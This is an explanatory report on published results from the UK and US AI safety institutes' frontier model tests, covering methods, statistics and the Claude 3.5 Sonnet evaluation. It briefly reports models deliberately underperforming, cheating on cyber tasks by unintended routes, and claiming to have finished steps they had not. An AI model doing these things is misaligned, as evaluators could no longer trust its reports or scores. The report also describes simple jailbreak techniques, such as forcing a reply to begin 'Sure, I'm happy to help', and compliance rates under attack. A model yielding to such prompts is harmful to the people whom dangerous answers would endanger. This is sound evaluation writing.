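# What government AI safety institutes have published about frontier models

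## The institutes, their access to models and how they test

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent such help. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute have produced most of the published results. They test many models before public release and publish some of their findings. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence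 (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

### Origins and legal position

The UK institute began as a task force, which the government made permanent on 2 November 2023 during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. Eleven countries also agreed with the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety tests. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair recalled that the government's science department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

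In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued that the state should test models because developers' own tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge. A government can judge a model's advice on weapons against what its own specialists know, which private testers mostly cannot do. The paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

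The United States and Singapore set up similar bodies in late 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, written at the time. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

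Both institutes have recently moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the British government broke up the science department and transferred the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*). The US institute formally remains a Commerce Department unit. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to put three of the institute's senior officials under the White House, and two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report there informally.

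Neither institute licenses models or has the power to block them. The British institute's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system "safe". In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for government access to frontier models. *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the clause that the order should not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A bad test result therefore has no automatic legal effect in either country; it can only inform a minister or persuade a developer to change something.

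### Access by agreement

The institutes have no legal powers, so they depend on developers for early access to models. Usually, a developer voluntarily agrees to let an institute run a pre-deployment test, meaning a test by outsiders before public release. The UK institute had begun such tests by February 2024. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them.

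Their first published joint test followed that autumn, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and is a fair example of how the arrangement works. The institutes' own engineers and subject specialists tested the model for a limited period, and Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. The public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out four weeks later. In it, the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

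The time for testing is short, and its length depends on the developer. The 2026 American framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, but only if the developer agrees. The White House settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests that August, Rozen reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not see what the tests involved.

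The model that testers get before release may be a snapshot that the developer later changes. It may also have different safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. Testers who want to know whether a model can write an attack program learn little from a refusal, so a version that refuses less is more useful for tests of ability. To test the safeguards themselves, they need the version that customers will use. Developers sometimes supply one and sometimes the other, and a result holds only for the version tested. The Sonnet summary limits its findings about safeguards to "the version of the safeguards" that each institute tested.

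None of this applies to models that are already public. Anyone with an account can test a released commercial model, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has posted for others to run and modify. The institutes test both kinds. They also use released models as reference models, giving them the same tasks as the new model and comparing the scores.

Other countries have also built institutes, and in May 2024 the UK institute set out to link them in a network that would share testing methods and spare developers from dealing with each government separately. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice for evaluations. It has published mostly on methods, while findings on particular frontier models come mainly from the UK and US institutes.

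### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions. Testers give a model several hundred questions on a subject such as laboratory biology. A second model usually grades the answers, and a human who knows the correct answers checks the grading. The score means more when human specialists have answered the same questions, because without this expert baseline it is hard to tell whether a score of 60% is alarmingly high or low. Even with a baseline, a question set measures only knowledge and reasoning on paper, and someone who can pass a virology exam may still be unable to do the lab work.

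Agent tasks come closer to real work. Testers place the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action, so that it can act in many steps. The model gets a goal in a virtual environment and works until it succeeds or reaches a limit on steps. A task might be to repair a program or speed up the training of a small AI model.

The standard agent task in computer security is capture-the-flag, an exercise that human hackers have long used for practice. The task's author hides a string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server. A model solves the task by producing the flag, so grading requires no judgement. The UK institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill a person would need for them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. These levels describe the tasks, so a model that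 solves a third of the apprentice tasks is not equivalent to a human apprentice, who would have a different mix of strengths and would probably fail different tasks.

A capture-the-flag task usually involves exploiting one weakness, whereas a real intrusion takes a series of connected steps. Cyber ranges try to reproduce that series in a simulated network of computers, where the model has to find a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a final target. Testers can record how many steps the model completes even if it doesn't reach the target. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute tested seven language models on two ranges it had built, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

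Some testing produces no score. In expert probing, a scientist watches the model work or questions it at length, and notes its strengths and mistakes. This can reveal problems that a fixed question set misses, such as when a model gives correct textbook answers but can't diagnose a failed experiment. But another scientist might judge the model differently, and the exercise is hard to repeat on the next model.

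Safeguard tests, unlike capability tests, check whether a malicious user could get the model to help with harmful requests. Specialists try to build a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer requests it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, is more serious because an attacker needs to find it only once. The Sonnet summary cautions that developers may have other defences besides those tested, and that developers, like the two countries, differ in what they count as a harmful request.

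Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task. One group gets the model, another gets only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and the uplift is the difference in how well they do the same task. These studies give the most direct evidence about misuse, because the concern is what a person could do with the model's help. The method can also measure benefits. In February 2026, the UK institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. But researchers have to recruit participants, train them and wait for them to finish, which is hard to do in a few weeks of access before release. The tests that are easiest to run in that time, especially question sets, give the least direct evidence of harm.

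### Repeated attempts and small samples

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a model had in order to interpret its solve rate. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing ten independent attempts, so its chance of at least one success is about 65%. In general, if the success rate on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten attempts, this is about 10% when p = 1% and 99.9% when p = 50%.

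This formula does not, however, work on the average score for a whole set of tasks. Two models can both score 50% at Pass@1 and differ widely at Pass@10. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half still scores 50% at Pass@10, while a model with an even chance on every task scores close to 100%. The gap between a model's Pass@1 and Pass@10 is therefore a rough measure of how erratic it is.

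Whether Pass@1 or Pass@10 matters more depends on the threat. Pass@10 is more relevant if an attacker can retry undetected and recognise success, as with a capture-the-flag task, while Pass@1 is more relevant if a failed first attempt would set off an alarm. One model's Pass@10 should not be compared with another's Pass@1.

The number of tasks matters as much as the number of tries. In the Sonnet test, the US institute used 40 public hacking challenges. The new model solved 13 of them (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%).

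The standard error is the usual measure of the luck in such a score. It is roughly how much the score would typically shift if the testers drew another 40 tasks of the same kind. For a solve rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), or about 7.6 percentage points when p = 0.35 and n = 40. A conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, here from about 20% to 50%. A gap of 2.5 points between two models is much smaller than that range. Both models took the same 40 tasks, which removes some of the luck from the comparison, but the gap is still only one task. The institutes warned that the smaller gaps might fall within the margin of error.

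Halving the standard error takes about four times as many tasks, around 160 here, and good agent tasks are expensive to build. The standard error also reflects only chance variation in which tasks were chosen. It doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble real hacking.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities through better prompts, better tools and a larger computing budget. Poor elicitation lowers scores and almost never raises them, so a careful reader treats a score as the least the model can do.

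Access to tools can greatly improve a model's test results. In the Sonnet test, the model alone scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions. When the US institute gave it bioinformatics software, its results improved and in some cases passed the experts'. Computing budget has a similar effect. The UK institute reported in mid-2026 that standard tests cap how much computation an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and even how fast the frontier seems to advance. An attacker with enough money and time could use more computation than these tests allow.

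Comparisons between models have the same problem, though less obviously. A scaffold that engineers have tuned for months on last year's model may suit this year's model badly and make it look weaker than it is. A few weeks of access leave little time to fix that. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, the UK institute published a trial of ten methods for detecting it.

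A score is not always a lower bound on a model's ability. A public task and its solution may have been in the model's training data, which is a good reason for the UK institute to write private tasks as well. It wrote 32 of the 47 cyber challenges it used to test Sonnet. A model may also cheat by reaching the flag in a way that the task's author didn't intend and that doesn't require the skill being tested. In July 2026 the UK institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score can be treated as a lower bound only if someone has read the transcripts and checked how the model reached the solution.

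## Five unnamed models: the UK's first results, May 2024

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. It had tested five large language models that were already available to the public. It disclosed only that "major labs" had released them, and it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The scores are now out of date. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were rapidly overtaking its expert baselines.

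The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests in April 2024 as part of what its chair, Ian Hogarth, called a baseline exercise. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published that October, explains that the institute tests public models from time to time so that it can compare new models with them. AISI had already tested one frontier model before release but had not reported the results. It had also published a few early findings in February, again without naming the models. One finding, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), was that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Unlike the May results, that finding did not include a human score for comparison.

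### Chemistry and biology

Specialists wrote more than 600 questions for the institute, which kept them private. The basic biology questions had answers in textbooks, while the advanced biology and advanced chemistry questions required knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience. A fourth group covered how to automate or outsource biology, which requires detailed knowledge of lab robots and of "cloud laboratories" that run experiments remotely. Some questions were phrased as a novice might ask them, with misconceptions the model had to notice, and others used the niche topics and jargon of an expert. The models had to write out their answers, so they could not score by guessing among options.

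The experts in the human baseline had PhDs or relevant work experience. They knew the question format, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each chemistry and automation question. Eleven experts each answered a share of the advanced biology questions. The institute ran each model five times and averaged the results.

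Another language model graded the answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The institute tuned this grader to agree with human experts, then checked it on answers it had held back. The grader rarely passed a wrong answer: it marked as correct less than 1% of the replies that humans had judged incorrect. It was less reliable about partial credit. The institute measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for luck:

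κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.8 between two humans and 0.52 between the automated grader and humans. If p_e were one third, for example, those values would mean two humans agreed on about 87% of answers, and the automated grader and a human agreed on about 68%.

Red, Purple and Blue did about as well as the experts. Green was marginally weaker (p < 0.05). Yellow gave incomplete or partially complete answers more often than the experts did (p < 0.001), but the grader and the humans disagreed about partial credit, so the size of Yellow's deficit is doubtful. Performance also varied somewhat by topic. Purple beat the experts at proposing experiments in advanced biology, where it suggested specific versions of the gene-editing technology CRISPR. When the institute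 asked for code to run lab robots, models sometimes invented functions that don't exist.

On short written questions, most models earned about the same marks as a handful of specialists who had a search engine and an hour, a striking result for software that answers in seconds. The institute summed this up more broadly as performance "at similar levels to humans with PhD-level training", and most news reports repeated some version of that. But "similar" seems to mean that the analysis found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two groups are equal, especially with two or three experts per question. The exercise also didn't test research design or laboratory work.

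The comparison with experts also does not show how much a model would help a novice, which is the usual worry about misuse. The institute had reported in February that web search and language models mostly gave people the same level of information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which search could not, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. By October 2024 the institute was warning against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

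### Hacking challenges

The institute tested cyber capabilities with 83 public capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students, 12 public challenges written for university students and 10 private challenges of its own. The scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and the ability to edit files. For harder challenges, it also included the specialist software that human competitors use.

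The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university set, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what a program does without its source code), but they could not solve the other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest category overall. Each model had three attempts at each challenge and needed only one success (Pass@3).

Models did about as well on the ten private challenges as on the public ones, so the institute concluded that the public scores were probably not due to solutions leaking into the training data. This is reasonable but weak evidence. For a model that solves half of ten challenges, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so a fairly large drop on the private set could have gone unnoticed.

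The tests measured what a model could do by itself on teaching exercises. They don't support the inference in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) that language models were probably not much help to attackers, because a model that fails alone may still help a person. In the institute's earlier work with the security company Trail of Bits, specialists judged that models might help novices with a limited number of attack tasks, though that study had no comparison group working without a model.

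### Agent tasks

The institute tested only Purple, Green and Blue as agents, mostly on software work. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take a skilled engineer less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take more than four hours and up to 20. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and a set by the evaluation group METR. An attempt ended when the agent finished or used up its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents were allowed 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

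Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. These are averages over ten runs of each task variant, so they follow a stricter rule than the cyber scores. No model finished a long task in any of five runs, though some reached early milestones. (The institute contradicted itself about Green, listing it among the models that took the long tasks and then stating that it had not assessed Green on them.)

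On short tasks, the agents often made small mistakes such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they made good plans but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished. A better scaffold might have caught some of these errors. The institute's scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, while the best one then available scored 32%, so the agent scores were probably somewhat lower than the same models could have achieved in April 2024.

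### Harmful requests

The safeguard tests covered Red, Purple, Green and Blue. Testers asked each model harmful questions, first plainly and then with a jailbreak. Some questions came from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The rest were private and asked for dangerous information that hardly anyone would need for an innocent purpose.

The jailbreaks were simple. Some inserted the question into a fixed template, and others used a few automated steps to write a prompt for each question. A well-known trick of this kind is to tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". For each model, the institute developed one attack on a small set of questions and then tested it on different questions. It needed only the standard software interface available to any paying customer.

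Without a jailbreak, most of the models complied with few requests, but Green answered up to 28% of the private harmful questions. With a jailbreak, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Allowing five attempts makes a large difference because an attack that works 37% of the time on a given question has about a 90% chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

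A jailbroken model might comply but give inaccurate answers. To check, the institute applied the attacks to harmless questions on related subjects and found no substantial fall in accuracy. It did not grade the accuracy of the harmful answers, so their quality can only be inferred from the harmless ones.

News outlets interpreted the same chart differently. Infosecurity Magazine put compliance over five attempts at 90% to 100%. Engadget, in *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, put it at 98% to 100% and did not mention that the figure covered five attempts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the safeguards in all five models were ineffective, although the institute had published jailbreak results for four of them.

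The institute kept each colour for the same model throughout, so readers could at least follow one model from test to test:

| Model | Chemistry and biology, compared with experts | Short agent tasks completed | Long agent tasks completed | Compliance without a jailbreak | Compliance with a jailbreak, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar | Not tested | Not tested | Relatively low | Almost every question |
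| Purple | Similar, better on some topics | 20–40% | None | Relatively low | Almost every question |
| Green | Marginally weaker | Under 10% | Unclear whether tested | Up to 28% (private questions) | Almost every question |
| Blue | Similar | 20–40% | None | Relatively low | Almost every question |
| Yellow | More partial answers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Green was the most likely to answer a plain harmful request, but it was also the least capable of the three agents.

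### Publishing without names

The institute did not explain in May why it had withheld the names, but it had written in February that it would publish only a selection of results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Naming Green publicly would also have embarrassed its developer, which might then have been slower to hand over its next model. The institute privately gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 a minister still cited "commercial and security sensitivities" when declining to tell Parliament which models the institute had been able to test.

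The case for withholding the names of these five models is weak. They were already on the market, so naming them would not have revealed an unreleased product. Attackers would also have learned little about which models to target, since simple jailbreaks worked on all four models tested. The exception is Green's 28%, which is also the result that a school or business choosing a chatbot would most have wanted to match to a product. When the institute was founded, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that the institute would make its work available to the world.

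Outsiders could not check the results. Anyone could download Inspect (the institute's testing software), HarmBench and the public hacking challenges, and run them on a model they thought was one of the five. But if they got a different score, they would not know whether the institute had made a mistake or they had picked the wrong model. The science questions and jailbreaks were private, and the institute had not yet set up its planned external panel to review its publications. Only a model's developer was in a position to dispute that model's results.

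Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to name the models when reporters asked. It also relayed the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of voluntary testing from three days earlier. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions, and quoted the BBC's technology editor, who doubted that OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models tested. The editor was very probably right, because the tests were in April and OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May.

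Because the models were unnamed, the results cast suspicion on the whole industry. *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024) set the findings beside safety statements by OpenAI, Meta and Google, though readers could not know whether any of the three had made one of the tested models. *AI guardrails tumble* (Wright, 2024) cited a study led from Flinders University that named its chatbots, so readers could act on its results. Three of the chatbots, running on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, refused only 5% of requests for health disinformation, while Anthropic's Claude 2 refused them all, even under jailbreaks.

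The jailbreak result would not have surprised specialists. That same week, the blogger thezvi (2024) wrote in *AI #65*, without discussing the institute's tests, that every major language model had well-known jailbreaks that nobody had fixed. The institute added a government's measurement of the problem on held-out questions and checked whether the answers stayed accurate.

Members of Parliament also wanted more disclosure. On 28 May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee also asked for a summary of the findings and whether any developer had refused to make changes. The request covered only pre-deployment tests, so even a full answer might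 not have identified the five models.

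## The joint US and UK test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Six months after publishing results for five unnamed models, the UK institute reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by name. The UK and US institutes had tested it together before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The upgraded model shares its name with a model from June 2024, the "older Sonnet". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test in one sentence.

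US AISI and UK AISI published a short summary, posted by NIST, and a 47-page technical report that covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, so most of these areas have two sets of results. Biology has only one because UK AISI withheld its findings.

The model worked as an agent in many of the tests. Before the full run, staff tried the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed the faults they found in the set-up.

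The reference models were the older Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, a new reasoning model. Staff tuned the scaffolds mainly for the two Sonnets. This tuning made the tests more likely to reveal a large jump in dangerous ability, but a small lead over OpenAI's models may come from the scaffold. Only the US institute's biology and hacking tests included o1-preview, so in the other capability tests the "best reference model" is the better of the older Sonnet and GPT-4o.

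### Biology

The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Its creators designed it to test more than textbook knowledge, according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a harder successor. The institute used five of its eight question sets and compared the model with PhD-level biologists, whose answers LAB-Bench's creators had collected.

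| Question set | Questions | Subject | Upgraded Sonnet compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with tools |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning how to cut, join and copy pieces of DNA | Clearly weaker, even with tools |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding faults in laboratory procedures | Clearly weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures from research papers | Clearly weaker |
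| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables from research papers | Similar |

The institute showed these scores as bars on a chart and gave no percentages. It considered the tests on sequences, cloning and protocols the most relevant to biological risk, because working with dangerous organisms requires the same skills.

The experts had been allowed to skip questions, but the models had to answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the experts the expected score of a random guess for each skipped question, which is a quarter of a mark if there are four options. This may slightly understate the experts' ability, since a biologist who doesn't know the answer can often rule out an option or two.

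On the sequence questions, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below the human experts without tools, but above both the experts and the reference models with them. A typical question asks how long the pieces will be when an enzyme cuts a given stretch of DNA, and one miscounted letter makes the answer wrong. Biologists use software for this, and the experts in the baseline had it too, so the institute gave the models a Python interpreter. It included standard packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction.

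Laurent and colleagues found the same weakness in later models, which still mishandled long, exact sequences but improved substantially when they could run code. The institute argued that when tools improve a model's results, those results give a more accurate picture of risk, because real users often have similar software.

Tools had no clear effect on the cloning questions, but the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. There were only 33 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about nine percentage points.

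*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treated the biology and safeguard results as alarming, but the biology results don't justify that alarm. The model beat the experts on only one of five question sets, by a small margin, and that set measures a skill for which ordinary software already exists. The institute didn't test knowledge of biological weapons, and it noted that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would better show the model's practical effect.

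The comparison with experts is now out of date. Laurent and colleagues report that by 2026, models scored near the maximum or above human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, including cloning.

### The UK institute's hacking tasks

The UK institute used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 15 from a public competition called CSAW and 32 private. Reviewers rated the skill a person would need for each task, separately for areas such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and working across a network. A "technical non-expert" on this scale is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran. The scale also has two levels for state-backed hackers, but none of the tasks were that hard.

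The prompts told the model very little, often just where the flag was. Each model had ten attempts at a task and needed one success (Pass@10):

| Task level | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Older Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |

The upgraded Sonnet solved nearly all the tasks at the lowest level and about a third of those at the next level, apprentice. It solved five apprentice tasks, and the older Sonnet solved four. All the models failed three tasks rated at practitioner level or above.

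The clearest improvement over the older Sonnet was in exploiting vulnerabilities, where the upgraded model solved 82% of 17 non-expert tasks, compared with 59% for the older one. In network operations, the upgraded model solved 72% of the non-expert tasks, compared with 61% for the older one, but it solved none of the four harder tasks. In planning and carrying out longer attacks, it failed all eight tasks that needed apprentice skills or above, though the institute had not designed the set to test those skills thoroughly.

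The institute named four tasks that the upgraded Sonnet solved and both the older Sonnet and GPT-4o failed. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in December, they ran both Sonnets again for comparison, and the older one solved three of the four. In that test, both Sonnets solved one of the three, "my first pwnie", in one attempt out of ten. A model with that success rate fails all ten attempts about a third of the time, so two equally capable models can get different results on such a task by chance.

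The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. This might mean that its training data included solutions to the public tasks, but the two sets of tasks were small and differed in difficulty, so the institute drew no firm conclusion.

### How the model responded to hints

The UK institute also measured how much help the upgraded Sonnet needed with three tasks it had failed alone. Testers either gave it hints about the solution or watched it work and, when it got stuck, edited its output or gave it guidance.

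One private task, "My Place", was of practitioner to expert difficulty and required the model to gain administrator rights by exploiting three vulnerabilities. The model consistently found two of them, but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, a cryptographic weakness at the core of the task, even with extra hints.

"Cookie Injection", a public apprentice-level task, required the model to obtain an administrator's login and change a website. The model sometimes proposed the right vulnerability but could not work out how to exploit it. Even after testers gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, it failed to write a working exploit.

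The third task, also at apprentice level, was to poison a DNS cache. A DNS cache stores the numerical addresses of websites, and an attacker who plants a false entry can send visitors to a machine of their choice. The model found every device on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but it could not carry out the plan even with a tester's help.

In all three tasks, the model was better at working out what to do than at doing it. This suggests a novice would have gained little on tasks like these, because the model fell short on the technical work, which a novice couldn't do either. A skilled attacker might have saved some time by using the model to look for vulnerabilities. But three tasks are too few to show how common this pattern was, and no novices or attackers took part.

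### The US institute's hacking tasks

The US institute used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, *Cybench*, 2024). The benchmark includes the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times measure difficulty more objectively than an expert's rating, although team sizes and rules differed between competitions.

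With ten attempts at each task, the upgraded Sonnet completed 13 tasks and o1-preview completed 14. On single attempts (Pass@1), the upgraded Sonnet averaged 26.5%, o1-preview 25.8%, the older Sonnet 25.3% and GPT-4o 19.0%. The first three scores differ by only about one point, and each has a standard error of more than six points.

Task difficulty mattered far more than the choice of model. The upgraded Sonnet solved nine tasks in at least nine attempts out of ten, and most of these had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less. The hardest task it solved, in two attempts out of ten, had taken the first team 75 minutes. None of the four models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken longer.

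Each attempt ended after 100 messages. Halving this limit would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's Pass@1 by less than one point, so the institute thought a higher limit would probably have raised the score only slightly.

The scaffold seems to have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues found that no model, including the older Sonnet, could solve a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes unless the task was broken into smaller questions. In the US institute's test, the same older Sonnet solved a 20-minute task in seven of ten attempts and a 32-minute task in four. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built kept a record of only its last three steps, while the institute's agent kept a full record. The institute had also fixed faults in some tasks and allowed ten attempts, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Still, two competent teams found different limits for the same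 model within a few months, which is a good reason to treat such limits as lower bounds.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks it was given in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

### Software and AI development

The US institute tested the models on nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program. One task is to train a program that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs, and another is to make a language model run faster.

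The institute converted each result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − baseline result) / (best human result − baseline result)

The baseline is the program the agent starts with, or a very simple solution if there is none. If the starting program is right 60% of the time, the best human entry 90% and the agent's version 75%, the agent scores 50%. The institute raised scores below zero to zero and lowered scores above 100% to 100%. Where it had no public ranking of human results, it used the highest possible result instead of the best human one, which makes the target harder to reach.

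The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% over five attempts at each task. The summary and the report's introduction list the best reference model, the older Sonnet, at 48%, but the detailed table lists it at 46%. The older Sonnet's nine task scores average 46%, so the 48% is probably a mistake. The table also wrongly lists GPT-4o's overall score as 22.5%, although the model's nine task scores average 34%.

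The upgraded Sonnet had the highest score on six of the nine tasks, but the older one did much better at speeding up the language model (47% against 10%). The institute found no statistically significant difference between the two Sonnets overall.

The UK institute used 14 families of tasks, each containing variations on one problem, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Area | Upgraded Sonnet | Older Sonnet | GPT-4o |
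|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Machine learning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 29% | 35% |

The machine-learning tasks were the longest, taking an expert one to six hours. The 5% reflects a few successes at fixing a faulty training run. None of the models wrote an efficient program for removing duplicates from a large set of sentences. The upgraded Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the others, but it didn't test its programs on a small sample first or measure which parts were slow. In its May results, the UK institute had also seen agents fail to test their work.

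Much of the upgraded Sonnet's general-reasoning improvement, which looks like the largest in these tests, comes from one family of tasks, "Calculate Profit". The institute gave every family equal weight in the average, so this one counted as much as any other despite having only four variations. The upgraded Sonnet scored 87% on it and GPT-4o 37%. Without it, the upgraded Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o falls from 12 points to about 5. The institute didn't run o1-preview on these tasks in November. In December, on a slightly different set, o1-preview had the highest general-reasoning score of any model tested.

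The UK institute acknowledged problems with its data. It had not run some tasks the intended number of times. Its records marked some attempts only as "incomplete", without showing whether the agent or the equipment had failed, so the institute may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. It believed it had fixed most of these problems but warned that the rest could bias the scores. Staff also had not read every transcript from the shorter tasks, so some correct answers in the wrong format may have counted as failures.

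These errors would mostly make the models look weaker than they were. They could also distort comparisons if they affected one model more than another, and the institute didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether they did. A two-point gap in software engineering is therefore very weak evidence of a difference between the models.

### Safeguards

Both institutes tried to get the upgraded Sonnet to answer harmful requests. They used jailbreaks that were already public or that the UK institute had developed earlier, and neither tailored an attack to the upgraded model. The tests therefore show what an attacker could do by reusing existing methods.

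The UK institute's main attack was one it had tuned on the older Sonnet. It tried the attack on requests from the public HarmBench set and on a private set about criminal activity, which it had developed with advice from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The table gives the share of requests with which each model complied:

| Request set | Older Sonnet, one try | Upgraded Sonnet, one try | Upgraded Sonnet, five tries |
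|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| Criminal activity | 97.1% | 71.8% | 85.3% |

The lower rates on a single try don't show that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Attacks usually work best on the model they were designed for, and two other attacks gave mixed results. One worked better on the upgraded Sonnet than on the older one (36% against 25% in one try), while the other worked much worse (19% against 53% in 20 tries).

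On the criminal-activity set, the upgraded Sonnet refused about 15% of requests in all five tries. If every request had had the same 71.8% chance of success on each try, almost none would have been refused all five times. The safeguards therefore seem to have been firm on some requests and weak on most of the others, which an average rate doesn't show.

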